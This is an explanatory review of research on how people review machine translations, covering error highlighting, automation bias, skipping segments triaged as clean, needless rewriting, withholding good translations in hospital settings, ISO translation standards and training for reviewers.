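Most translators didn't like the highlights. They generally found them fairly accurate but not useful for speed or quality, and they liked highlights made by people no better. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some said they had started ignoring the highlights and checking each sentence because the highlights missed errors. Most said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors. Their edits suggest otherwise for at least some of them, so asking translators isn't enough for a hospital to decide whether highlights work.

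Scoring the quality of each sentence is a simpler aid that may save time. *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (2025) found that these scores significantly reduced the time student translators took to post-edit from English into Chinese. But people can also save time by checking less, so working faster helps only if they catch as many errors as before.

### Starting from the software's list of errors

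In a related task, people mark errors without correcting them so that companies and researchers can compare translation systems. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether these annotators work better when GPT-4 marks errors first. They hired 21 professional translators to judge English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. The annotators could delete, move or add marks, and then scored each segment from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted GPT-4 to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole sentence for a missed error.

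The software's marks saved annotators only about 10% of their time, reducing it from 58 seconds per segment to 52. Time per marked error, the paper's headline figure, fell from 71 seconds to 31, mainly because there were more than three times as many marks. GPT-4 supplied about 1.5 marks per segment, compared with about 0.5 from people working alone.

Agreement improved more, with the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same segments rising from 0.38 to 0.53. When annotators repeated the task two months later, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.49, compared with 0.22 without the software. But two people who start from the same marks may agree because they make the same mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues accept this for the marks but argue that the scores were the annotators' own. Still, seeing the marks first could influence both annotators' scores in the same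 way, and the average score did fall from 81.8 to 76.7. The scores also came closer to those of independent experts, which is more reassuring than agreement alone.

The researchers tested for automation bias in three ways:

- They compared how many marks annotators added, removed and kept at the beginning and end of the task. The amount stayed the same, so people didn't drift into accepting everything.
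- They corrupted some translations and left the corrupted words unmarked. For instance, the end of "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "squirrels are never". Annotators with the software's marks caught the corrupted words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without.
- They looked at what happened after annotators met one of these corrupted translations. The share of the software's marks they accepted fell from 84% just before to 73% just after, which suggests that they noticed the software had let them down.

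Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low, but annotators with the software scored the corrupted version below the original less often (76% of cases) than those without it (86%). The corrupted words were also nonsense, which is far easier to notice than a missing "not", yet professionals left 29% of them unmarked with the software and 44% without it.

While that experiment tested missed errors, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested false marks. The researchers gave 18 professional translators texts in which someone had already marked errors, and added "major error" marks to words that three earlier annotators had all considered fine. On average, the translators kept 13% of the false marks in Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in English-to-German ones. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few translators kept many of the false marks,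 including one who kept 79%.

Riley and colleagues also had people review their own earlier error marks. The reviewers deleted about a tenth of the marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in one language pair and 41% in the other. Professionals evidently miss many errors on a first pass, with or without software highlights, and a second look may help as much as highlighting does.

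### Skipping what the software marks as clean

Companies often use quality estimation for triage, sending only the doubtful segments to a person. In Zouhar and colleagues' annotation task, GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and the annotators added none in 88% of those. The team estimated that skipping all the segments in which GPT-4 found no errors would have saved almost a quarter of the work and hardly changed the ranking of the translation systems.

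But a few missed errors matter much less in a ranking than in a translation that a patient relies on. In every 100 segments, about 24 would go unread, and about three of those would contain at least four errors in total. Annotators marked about 163 errors per 100 segments, so roughly 3% of the errors would reach the reader unreviewed. However, many of the 163 were first marked by the software, and some may have been false. If the true number were closer to the 45 that people marked without help, the four missed errors would be about a tenth of the total.

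Annotators also differ in how thoroughly they look for errors. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 marked three times as many errors as unaided annotators did. In Riley and colleagues' study, people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did, one of which was also based on GPT-4. More thorough annotators would probably have found more errors in the "clean" segments.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences contain a harmful error, and the software marks 700 sentences as clean, including 10 of those 50. Nobody will look at those 10, so 20% of the harmful errors will be missed, even though only 1.4% of the sentences marked clean are wrong.

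The reviewer then reads the other 300 sentences and misses some errors there too. Let *k* be the share of errors in the skipped sentences and *c* the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. Then

Share of errors reaching the reader = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *c*)

If the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful errors in the sentences they read, about the rate for planted errors in *QE4PE*, 52% of all harmful errors get through. These are the 20% in sentences the reviewer doesn't read, plus 40% of the other 80%. Reading all 1,000 sentences at the same catch rate would let through 40%. Triage therefore cuts the reading by 70% but raises the number of harmful errors that get through from 20 to 26.

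The reviewer could also use the time saved to read the doubtful sentences more carefully. If that raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, triage would let through the same 20 errors as a full review, and at a higher rate it would let through fewer. If a manager cuts the reviewer's hours when introducing triage, the extra errors remain. Before choosing a threshold, an organisation would need to have people read a sample of the "clean" sentences to estimate *k*.

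### Do fluent translations hide errors from translators too?

Readers who can't check the source text tend to trust fluent translations. Translators can check it, but fluent output might still make them less careful. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) examines this by comparing students' post-editing before and after Google switched to neural translation. In 2014, 43 Japanese students post-edited the older statistical system's translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, just after the switch, 28 other students post-edited the neural system's translation of the same passage.

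| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors before editing | 31 | 10 |
| Share that students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors but still produced a better text, because that system made far fewer errors. They also found the two tasks about equally tiring. Yamada suggests that neural errors are harder to correct because they resemble those a human translator would make. Both groups fell short of the 85% correction rate that he uses as the professional standard. The study behind that figure also found that post-editors fixed fluency problems but left relatively many errors of meaning.

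The students may have corrected a smaller share of errors in the neural version because the new system no longer made the easy ones, rather than because fluent output made them less alert. Suppose the older translation contained 10 hard errors, which students corrected 68% of the time, and 21 easier ones, which they corrected 82% of the time. Their overall rate would be about 77.5%. Without the 21 easier errors, it would fall to 68% even if the students were just as alert. The two groups also came from different universities and years, and with only 10 major errors in the neural version, one unusually difficult error could account for much of the difference.

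Better machine output seems to lead to better final texts in other work too. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared three translation systems on specialised texts and found that the worse a system's output was, the worse the translators' corrected versions tended to be. When experts in language technology edited the same output, this pattern didn't hold for the weakest system, and judges rated the experts' versions higher on average than the translators'.

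### When errors are rare

As translation systems improve, reviewers will read longer stretches of correct text between errors. Zouhar and colleagues warn of gradual over-reliance, in which people see so many unproblematic cases that they start approving them without really checking. Their example is cancer diagnosis, where most results are negative, so it may not apply equally to translation. They did not find this effect among their own annotators, but errors were common in that experiment. The software marked about three in every four segments, and for every 100 segments there were 12 deliberately corrupted ones. Sarti and colleagues also chose documents in which software had found at least three errors. Khoong and colleagues judged 2% of sentences in Spanish discharge instructions potentially harmful, so a reviewer of such instructions might read 50 sentences to find one such error.

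A reviewer could miss more errors under those conditions without getting worse at telling good translations from bad. If almost every suspicion proves unfounded, someone who starts out like the strict reviewer described earlier may slowly become like the lenient one, who missed more than four times as many errors.

An organisation could check for this by planting errors in real work, as these researchers did in their experiments, and measuring the share of them each reviewer catches. The planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, given how Zouhar and colleagues' annotators reacted to the corrupted translations. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before the text reached a patient.

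## When do reviewers reject or rewrite good translations?

Reviewers can also trust machine translation too little. A doctor may hold back an accurate Spanish discharge sheet, or a translator may replace correct words with other correct words. A clinic may refuse to use translation software at all and send its patients home with instructions in English. These forms of under-trust have different causes. Researchers have counted needless rewriting fairly carefully and have run a few experiments on withholding, but there is very little evidence about refusal.

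### Rewriting text that was already correct

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, had 33 translation students post-edit a short BBC text machine-translated from English into Finnish. Each student worked on output from a neural system, an older statistical one and a rule-based one. The instructions were to do "light" post-editing, keeping as much of the machine's text as possible and correcting meaning and grammar but not style.

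The researchers then judged every edited word. They called an edit necessary if the machine's version had the wrong meaning or broke a rule of Finnish, and unnecessary if the edit only changed the style or swapped one acceptable word for another. For most of the texts, two researchers judged each edit separately and agreed about 90% of the time on whether it was necessary.

| System | Edits | Unnecessary | Unnecessary and introduced an error |
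|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,667 | 37% | 2.8% |
| Statistical | 1,499 | 29% | 2.5% |
| Rule-based | 1,972 | 64% | 3.2% |

The students made the most needless changes to the rule-based output. Nearly four in five of the words they deleted from it could have stayed. Many were probably pronouns, which Finnish speakers can often leave out, so a text that keeps them all may sound stilted without being wrong. If so, the students made the opposite mistake to readers who accept a wrong translation because it reads well.

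Needless edits can introduce errors as well as waste time. In an earlier pilot on five of these students, Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, classed 271 of 679 edits (40%) as unnecessary. Of the 59 edits that left an error in the text, 36 were unnecessary. Some of these new errors came from deletions that removed information. The students overlooked just as many words (36) that did need correcting.

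The student who edited the fewest words (89) had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, but also accounted for more than half of the overlooked errors. The student who edited the most (169) introduced the most errors through needless changes. Five students are too few to establish a pattern, but these two resemble the lenient and strict reviewers from signal detection theory.

Other studies have found needless changes too, though they counted different things, so their rates can't be averaged:

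- A 2013 thesis by de Almeida on two Romance languages, which Koponen and Salmi cite, put preferential changes at 16% to 25% of the cases analysed. Editors introduced new errors in about 5%.
- In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, experts in language technology replaced a correct translation with another correct one in 20.4% of annotated cases, compared with 11.3% for translators. The experts made a correct translation worse in 6.8% of cases and the translators in 6.0%.
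- *skLEP* (2025), which presents a set of language tests for Slovak, describes a check on 30 machine-translated samples that a native speaker had chosen to correct and 30 that the speaker had left alone. Annotators thought that 16 of the corrected samples had been fine already. Only one of the others needed a correction, for a missing capital letter.

Reviewers who rewrite correct machine translations don't necessarily distrust the machine. Koponen and colleagues point out that revisers also rewrite correct human translations. Nitzke and Gros, in a chapter of Koponen, Mossop and colleagues' *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, call both "over-editing". Unclear instructions also contribute. In another study that Koponen and Salmi describe, three trainees understood the guidelines on grammar and meaning but interpreted those on style differently, and later said they had spent a lot of time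 on unnecessary stylistic changes.

Whether an edit is unnecessary also depends on what the text is for. Finnish has singular and plural forms of "you", and the machine had mixed them. The researchers classed edits that made the forms consistent as unnecessary because the task was light post-editing, but a hospital might reasonably want a consistent leaflet. Many of the language-technology experts were editing abstracts of their own papers for publication, and they were entitled to prefer their own wording. The 37% for neural output therefore depends on the instructions, and a stricter brief would make some of those edits necessary.

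### Does the word "machine" put people off?

Researchers can show people the same translation under different labels to separate distrust of machines from dislike of the text. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson (2023) did this online with 284 people, some of them translators. The translation was for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. Some participants believed a person had translated the text, while others believed a machine had.

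Both translators and non-translators rated the text lower when they thought it was machine-translated. They considered it less accurate and reliable, worse at conveying cultural and emotional difference, and less likely to help the worker. Since the words were identical, the label must have caused the lower ratings.

Rating a translation lower because it is labeled "machine translated" may be reasonable. Someone who can't compare a translation with its source has to judge it partly by where it came from, and in the Seattle hospital study, professional translations were safer than machine translations in Somali, Chinese and Vietnamese. A lower rating makes less sense from someone who can read both texts and find the errors directly. Asscher and Glikson also measured opinions rather than decisions, so their experiment doesn't show how many good translations hospital staff would withhold because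 of the label.

Raters in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) edited human and machine translations from German without knowing which were which. In English, they changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments, and significantly fewer of the human ones. They also changed more of the machine-translated segments in French, but in Italian they changed more of the human ones, though that difference was not significant. The raters evidently left a lot of machine translation alone when they judged only the text, but the study had no group that knew the origin, so it can't show how much a label would have changed their editing.

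*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* surveyed professional post-editors, who clearly preferred an imprecise match from a translation memory (a store of earlier translations) to machine output. But when asked whether they would rather edit human or machine translation in general, they gave answers spread evenly around the middle of the scale.

No one seems to have directly repeated the label experiment with current systems. The nearest recent evidence comes from the study of novels, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, in which 15 readers compared published human translations with translations by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After reading both versions of an excerpt, they correctly identified the machine's in 17 of 30 comparisons, close to chance. But in 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. The published totals imply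 that these 28 include all 11 comparisons in which they preferred the machine's version.

These readers seem to have assumed that humans wrote the good translations and machines wrote the bad ones. Some also relied on poor clues, such as the number of dashes or the idea that AI doesn't swear. Nobody told them which version was which, so they may have guessed that the version they liked was human, rather than liked it because they thought it was human. Still, if people credit good machine translations to humans, they may not learn that machine translation has improved.

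### Withholding a good translation

The experiment with COVID-19 guidance in Spanish measured decisions directly. All five bilingual judges had approved its ten good translations. Half contained no planted error, and the rest had only a small one, such as a synonym or a change in word order. Without an aid, participants still wanted a bilingual review for 27% of them.

An aid can reassure people about a good translation or make them doubt one that they were about to share. Ki and colleagues recorded how often each happened:

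| Aid | Good translations first withheld, then shared | Good translations first shared, then withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 23 | 20 |
| Explanation | 24 | 31 |
| Back-translation | 31 | 10 |
| Question table | 29 | 16 |

Written explanations therefore made people slightly less willing to use good translations overall. A language model asked to assess a translation may well produce a minor criticism of its style, which these readers couldn't tell from a serious one.

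A rate of false alarms that seems tolerable for single sentences can block most good pages if the reviewer withholds a whole page because of one suspicious sentence. Suppose a page has ten sentences, all correct, and the reviewer's doubts about each are independent. At the unaided rate of 27%, the chance that the reviewer approves the page is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. With the question table, which brought the rate down to 15%, the chance is still about 20%. These chances would be higher if doubts cluster, as errors do.

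### Why an experiment makes caution look better

The table shows what a hypothetical cautious reviewer, who rejects 90% of wrong translations and 40% of good ones, would do with two sets of 1,000 translations. In the first set, 46% are wrong, which matches the share of inadequate translations in the experiment with doctors by Mehandru and colleagues. In the second set, only 5% are wrong.

| | 46% wrong | 5% wrong |
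|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations rejected | 414 of 460 | 45 of 50 |
| Good translations rejected | 216 of 540 | 380 of 950 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 66% | 11% |
| Good translations rejected for each wrong one stopped | 0.5 | 8.4 |

With *p* as the share of translations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good ones rejected, the calculation is

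Share of rejections that are justified = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors and equally suspicious in both columns, but about two in three rejections are correct in the first column and about one in nine in the second. Someone who did well in an experiment where many translations contained errors could therefore review the same way at work and find that most of the translations they rejected were good.

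The reviewer is unlikely to notice having rejected good translations. A patient who never receives a good translation can't complain about it, and unless somebody checks the rejected translations, the reviewer may count all 425 rejections as errors caught. If a wrong translation harms a patient, people may ask who approved it. Fear of that blame also encourages rejection, as it did for the nephrologist who wouldn't use Google Translate for consent.

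### What it costs to withhold a translation

The consequences of rejecting a good translation depend on what the patient gets instead. If an interpreter or translator is available, rejection mainly causes delay, such as the family physician's 15 minutes on hold, and takes up the professional's time. Based on the linguists' speeds in the study of children's discharge instructions, a hospital that throws out a usable draft and starts again spends about ten extra minutes on every 75 words.

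If nobody is available, the patient may leave with instructions they can't read. An interpreter's spoken explanation at discharge only partly makes up for this. Mehandru and colleagues argue that interpreting alone is not enough to help patients recall what to do afterwards, and they cite a systematic review in support. They also cite research linking poor understanding of discharge instructions with patients not following them. A written translation gives the patient something to consult at home.

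This also applies when staff never try machine translation. Of the 65 doctors in that experiment, about 90% saw patients with limited English at least every two weeks, but only 31% reported using Google Translate monthly or more often to write discharge instructions. Some of the rest may have had professional translators, and some may have handed out instructions in English. The 8% figure that Khoong cites for written instructions in the patient's preferred language suggests that handing out English instructions is common. Nobody seems to have followed patients to measure the harm when a doctor refuses a usable translation.

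### When is caution worth the cost?

Defenders of caution reply that one serious error can do more harm than many delays. Waiting an hour for an interpreter annoys a patient, but a mistranslation that leaves them taking a medicine the doctor meant to stop may kill them.

This is a good argument, but how many delays an error can outweigh depends on the numbers. The earlier cost rule assumed that putting a wrong translation right costs little. Suppose instead that every rejected translation, good or bad, leaves the patient with nothing to read, at a cost of *W*. Let *H* be the average cost of using a wrong translation, and ignore the cost of the review itself. Compared with using everything unreviewed, the reviewer saves *dpH* and causes a cost of *W* for every rejection. Review is therefore worthwhile when

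*W* ÷ *H* < *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is the share of rejections that are justified, which is 66% when 46% of translations are wrong and 11% when 5% are wrong. The reviewer's caution therefore reduces harm overall only if a wrong translation does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a missing one in the first case, and at least 9.4 times as much in the second.

Suppose a wrong medication instruction costs $40,000 on average and 5% of translations are wrong. Withholding a translation is then justified if it costs less than about $4,200. If an interpreter can go through the page by phone within the hour, withholding might cost $100, and the defenders of caution are clearly right. If there is no interpreter, and a patient without readable instructions is likely to miss a course of antibiotics and come back much sicker, withholding might cost $6,000, and the cautious reviewer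 does more harm than good. If 46% of translations were wrong, the limit would rise to about $26,000, and caution would be justified in this case too.

These dollar figures are invented, and *H* is easy to overestimate because it is an average over all wrong translations, many of which are harmless. In Khoong and colleagues' Chinese sample, 19% of sentences were wrong but only 8% were potentially harmful, so the average cost of a wrong sentence would be less than half the cost of a harmful one. For an appointment reminder, *H* may be so low that withholding a translation is rarely worthwhile.

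A hospital can also reduce *W* instead of asking reviewers to accept more risk. It could send rejected drafts to a translator for correction, or give the patient the approved parts of a page and have an interpreter explain the rest. The second option needs care, because a patient who receives most of the instructions in Chinese may not realise that the line about the kidney medicine is missing.

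## What must a reviewer know, and can it be learned?

A hospital can make its reviewers stricter or more lenient just by changing what it tells them. Getting them to distinguish good translations from bad ones is harder and depends partly on what they know. Four kinds of competence matter: knowledge of both languages, knowledge of the subject, skill in comparing two texts, and knowledge of how machine translation fails. Many reviewers have only one or two of these.

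Suppose a doctor prescribes 50 mcg of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and the software's Spanish translation gives the dose as 50 mg. "Mcg" stands for micrograms, so the translated dose is a thousand times too high. A receptionist fluent in English and Spanish may not know the abbreviation and may assume that "mg" is how Spanish speakers write it. A pharmacist who speaks no Spanish could catch the mistake, because they can still read the number and unit and would know the dose is far too high. But a pharmacist who can't read Chinese could not tell that a Chinese sentence mistakenly tells the patient to keep taking a kidney medicine.

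| Competence | An error it helps to catch | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages | "Girls in glasses" for small screens | A dose in mg instead of mcg |
| The subject | A dose in mg instead of mcg | A sensible but wrong instruction in a language the reviewer can't read |
| Comparing texts | A missing line about a child's rescue medicine | A technical term that the reviewer wrongly believes is right |
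| How MT fails | "Hold" translated in its everyday sense | An error in a sentence with nothing suspicious about it |

Comparing texts is a separate skill from knowing the languages. Fewer than half of the professional translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment restored a missing "no" in a biomedical abstract, though all of them presumably knew the word. To find an omission, a reviewer has to check that each part of the source appears in the translation. Someone who mainly reads the translation, and glances at the source only when something sounds odd, will miss a line that was left out.

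Reviewers who know how machine translation fails know where to look for errors, but often can't tell whether one has occurred. A doctor who can't read Chinese may know that software can give "hold" its everyday meaning in an instruction about medication, but can't tell whether the Chinese translation has done so. The doctor can write "stop taking" instead.

The competences also depend on one another. "Hold the kidney medicine" is ambiguous even in English, so a bilingual reviewer who has never worked in a hospital might approve a translation that tells the patient to keep it. A hospital could pair the reviewer with a nurse, but the reviewer would still have to realise there is something to ask about.

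### What the translation standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant voluntary standards. *Translation services* (2015), or ISO 17100, covers translation by people, and *Translation services* (2017), or ISO 18587, covers the correction of machine translation. Both apply to translation providers, which can include a hospital's in-house translation department but not a doctor using Google Translate.

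Under ISO 17100, a translator needs six competences:

- translating according to the client's specifications
- understanding the source language and writing fluently in the target language
- researching unfamiliar terms and subjects
- knowing both cultures
- using the technical tools
- understanding the subject well enough to use its style and terminology

The provider must also hold documents showing that the translator has a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating.

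A second person, the reviser, compares the translation with the source. Revisers need everything a translator needs, plus experience of translating or revising in the subject. ISO uses "reviewer" in a narrower sense, for a subject specialist who reads only the translation. That person might well query 50 mg of levothyroxine, but wouldn't notice a missing instruction unless it left an obvious gap.

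The list covers the languages, the subject and, through revision, the comparison of texts. The research requirement is also useful, since a translator who looks up "mcg" doesn't need to know it already. The list doesn't include knowledge of how machine translation fails, probably because machine translation followed by post-editing is outside the scope of ISO 17100.

ISO 18587 fills that gap by setting requirements for post-editors' competences, qualifications and professionalism, and an annex gives guidance on training them. The provider must also have a process for deciding whether a text is suitable for machine translation, because that depends on the system, the languages, the subject and the style. The requirements cover full post-editing, which aims at a result comparable to human translation. Light post-editing aims only at a text people can understand. That is not enough for a discharge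 sheet, because an instruction such as "Keep taking the kidney medicine" can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

Parts of ISO 18587 are out of date. Its introduction says that no system produces output equal to human translation, but the Seattle hospital study found potentially harmful errors in the same share of machine-translated and professionally translated Spanish sections. A revision began in October 2023, and Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for a translation trade body, gives October 2026 as the expected publication date. The draft she describes puts more weight on the customer's needs and on risk assessment, and adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. ISO's catalogue lists the 2017 edition as published and due for revision.

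The revision of ISO 17100 is at an earlier stage. ISO registered the project in July 2025, and a working group has since prepared a draft. One disputed point, according to Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, is whether machine translation should remain outside the standard. Some people want to merge the two standards because translators now work with machine suggestions in much the same programs either way.

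Another dispute is whether post-editing counts as the compulsory revision by a second person. If it does, the post-editor meets the requirement by revising the machine's translation. If it counts as the initial translation, somebody else still has to revise it. Suppose each person catches 60% of serious errors, independently of the other. One person would then miss 40% of the errors, but only 16% would get past both. The real figure for two people would probably be higher, because translators often overlook the same errors, such as the missing "no".

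### Qualified is not the same as reliable

ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge, experience and skills to get the intended results. But the three routes to qualification under ISO 17100 are based on degrees and years of work, so a translator could qualify without being tested on how many planted errors they can find in a text.

That matters because professionals can miss many errors. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, professionals without highlights corrected 44% of the planted serious errors. Better-qualified people probably do better than others, but neither standard provides evidence of how much better.

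Qualification rules also work best for languages with plenty of university courses. Critics quoted by Balbo call the ISO 17100 requirements Eurocentric and say they don't suit languages with fewer resources. These are often the languages in which machine translation is worst. In Seattle, 92% of the machine-translated Somali sections contained a potentially harmful error. A hospital therefore needs a reviewer far more for Somali than for Spanish, but may find it much harder to hire one with the required qualifications.

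### Learning to spot a system's mistakes

An experiment with French recordings comes closer to testing whether people can learn to review. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied how people form a mental model of a translation system, meaning an understanding of what it does well and badly. They hired 45 people online to play a game with 16 questions.

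In each round, a participant could listen to a short French passage, sentence by sentence, and read a machine translation of each sentence into English. A language model, Mistral 7B, answered a multiple-choice question about the passage from the English text, so participants couldn't rely on their general knowledge. Their job was to give the model good enough English. They could accept each translated sentence as it was or order a professional re-translation.

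The model could answer all 16 questions correctly from a professional translation. In 11 of the passages, the machine translation contained an error that made the model answer wrongly, and in the other five it was good enough.

A correct answer earned 12 points, less a deduction for re-translation, and a wrong answer lost six. In a passage of four sentences, the deduction was three points for each sentence re-translated. A participant who accepted the one bad sentence in such a passage therefore ended up 18 points worse off than if it had been fine. If the other sentences are fine, re-translating a sentence is worthwhile when the chance that it is bad is above 3 ÷ 18, or about 17%. This is the earlier rule for when to review, which compares *p* with *R* ÷ *H*, applied to much lower stakes than a drug instruction.

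Participants rated their French on a five-point scale. Han and colleagues sorted them into basic, intermediate and fluent groups, then moved some people up or down according to how well they judged translation quality in four extra tasks.

Intermediate and fluent participants improved with practice. On the researchers' trend lines, their accuracy (the share of questions that the model ended up answering correctly) rose by about 28 and 24 percentage points respectively from the first question to the last. They also earned between two and three more points per question by the end. In the basic group, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points, but the points earned per question stayed flat. This group got more answers right by ordering more re-translations, which used up the extra points.

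In a hospital, reviewers using the basic group's strategy would send more and more sentences to a translator. That is safer than approving everything, but the reviewers would not get better at choosing which sentences to send.

### Transcripts and highlights

Han and colleagues also assigned participants to one of three conditions. Some had no aid. Others saw a transcript of the French, generated by the same system that produced the translation. The rest saw highlights on the English words that another program, XCOMET, had marked as wrong. The table gives average final scores, with the number of people in brackets.

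| Aid | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlights | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) | 38.5 | 70.0% |

A transcript can show that the software misheard something. If a speaker says *poisson* (fish) and the transcript has *poison*, a reader with some French can see why "poison" appears in the English. Someone with very little French may not notice, and someone fluent can hear the difference without the transcript. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent participants did worse with transcripts because they read them instead of listening carefully.

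People with highlights got the most answers right but the fewest points, because they often ordered a re-translation of anything highlighted. By an estimate based on the scoring rule, participants with no aid ordered re-translations of about 35% of the sentences in passages they answered correctly, compared with 38% for those with transcripts and 50% for those with highlights.

Han and colleagues conclude that highlights encourage over-reliance and do little to help people understand the system. They may be right about understanding, but whether highlights lead to worse decisions depends on how harmful a missed error is. If people had behaved the same way but lost more than about 16 points for a wrong answer instead of six, those with highlights would have outscored those with no aid. With a penalty above about 41 points, they would also have outscored those with transcripts. A mistranslated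 drug dose could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary re-translation.

### How much can 45 people show?

Each combination of aid and language level had only four to seven people, so one unusually good or careless participant could change an average a lot. The benefit of transcripts comes entirely from the intermediate group, where six people with transcripts averaged 56.7 and five without averaged 30.0. That difference was statistically significant, but 30.0 was the lowest of all nine averages, below even those for people with basic French. Overall, people with transcripts scored 2.9 points higher than those without, or only 1.4 points higher if the three language levels count equally.

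The average participant scored 45, which is a little better than guessing but far from reliable. If each faulty passage had one bad sentence, someone who ordered a random half of the sentences in every passage would score about 30, and the model would answer about 66% of the questions correctly. A perfect player would score about 159 if every passage had four sentences.

The way Han and colleagues adjusted the language groups may also have made the higher groups look like faster learners. They used four tasks spread through the game, one before every four questions, so someone with modest French who quickly learned to recognise bad translations could move up a group. Han and colleagues don't report shuffling the questions or testing whether the trends were significant. If the later questions were easier, scores would rise without anyone learning, although that wouldn't explain why the basic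 group fell behind.

Only the fluent group clearly did better than the others, finishing with 57.0 points on average. Intermediate participants finished with 40.5 and basic ones with 38.5. That difference wasn't significant, which doesn't fit the paper's heading that a little bilingualism goes a long way. Similarly, in the museum experiment, some knowledge of Spanish didn't protect people from harmful errors, though visitors saw only two faulty translations each and so had little opportunity to improve.

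What participants learned may not stay useful either. They improved fastest on passages where the English was unnatural or incomplete, and when asked afterwards what to look for, they most often mentioned unnatural, literal translation. Relying on that sign may mislead them when a newer system makes fewer clumsy errors.

The highlights, on the other hand, were better than a real reviewer could expect. XCOMET found the errors by comparing the machine's output with a correct English translation, which a hospital relying on machine translation wouldn't have.

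### Machine translation literacy

Someone who doesn't know the language can still learn about the software. Lynne Bowker and Jairo Buitrago Ciro introduced the term "machine translation literacy" in their 2019 book *Machine Translation and Global Research*, with a focus on scholars who use machine translation to read and publish research. They teach users where it can go wrong, and one chapter is about writing text that software can translate easily.

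*MT Literacy* (O'Brien and Ehrensberger-Dow, 2020) defines literacy more broadly, as understanding how the software works, when it suits the task, and what can follow from relying on it. The paper applies the idea to translators and to crisis communication, academic writing and patents. *(Re)defining machine translation literacy* (Bindels, Pluymaekers and Dorst, 2025) proposes defining literacy as a process instead of a set of competences.

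By any of these definitions, a doctor can be literate without being able to check a single translated sentence. The knowledge is still useful because it might lead the doctor to call an interpreter for Somali, correct "low back stain" before translating it, or avoid trusting a translation just because it reads well. The doctor can do some of this before there is any output to review.

It is much less clear whether teaching this leads to better decisions, because studies tend to measure knowledge or attitudes instead. *Machine Translation Literacy in the age of GenAI* examines how students in Finland, Belgium and the Netherlands understand machine translation and how they think it differs from human translation. The museum study found that visitors were less willing to reuse the tool after some kinds of error. Visitors often wanted to talk afterwards about why the software makes mistakes,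 but *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* did not measure whether taking part had taught them anything.

A course could change doctors' attitudes a great deal without improving their decisions. Doctors who become warier will reject more good translations as well as more bad ones, and if a test counted only the errors they caught, the course would look like a success.

Han and colleagues did measure decisions, and their scoring penalised needless caution as well as missed errors. But they tested practice in a game, not a course, and had no comparison group that learned some other way. The game also scored every answer, whereas nobody scores a doctor's decisions at work. If practice is what helps, a hospital would have to organise it, using translations with known errors.

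Advice on how to write text for translation software also needs testing. Correcting typos probably helps, given what Khoong and colleagues found, but the feedback that Zouhar and colleagues gave people on their English didn't improve the final translations.

### Can a trained non-speaker review safely?

Some evidence supports training people who don't speak the language. The intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian were right more often when they were confident, so experience with machine translation may teach people when to trust their own judgment. English speakers using the question-and-answer table stopped 69% of bad Spanish translations. A non-speaker may also be the only person available, and a doctor knows better than most bilinguals what a dosing error could do.

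The opposing view is that only someone who reads both languages can tell whether a fluent, sensible sentence means what the source means. Training can't supply the missing information. A doctor who can't read Chinese could know everything about neural networks and still approve a wrong instruction if the back-translation hides the error. The basic group in the French experiment, who knew at least a little of the language, didn't earn more points after 16 rounds of practice.

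This is the stronger argument when the text is dangerous, but it doesn't show that any bilingual is a safe reviewer. Suppose 8% of the sentences are harmful, as in Khoong and colleagues' Chinese sample, and a non-speaker with a good aid stops 69% of those. About 2.5% of the original sentences would still be harmful and approved, so a ten-sentence page would have about a 22% chance of reaching the patient with at least one harmful sentence. At the professionals' rate of about 60% with highlights, the chance would be about 28%. Those chances are far below the 57% for an unreviewed page, but still too high for drug instructions.

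Those figures don't mean that non-speakers are better reviewers. The non-speakers judged Spanish sentences one at a time, and half of the sentences were bad, whereas the professionals were looking for 13 planted errors in about 6,800 words. The answer key in the Spanish study also came from bilingual judges, which presupposes that bilinguals know best. A professional who finds an error can also correct it, while a non-speaker can only withhold the text or pass it on.

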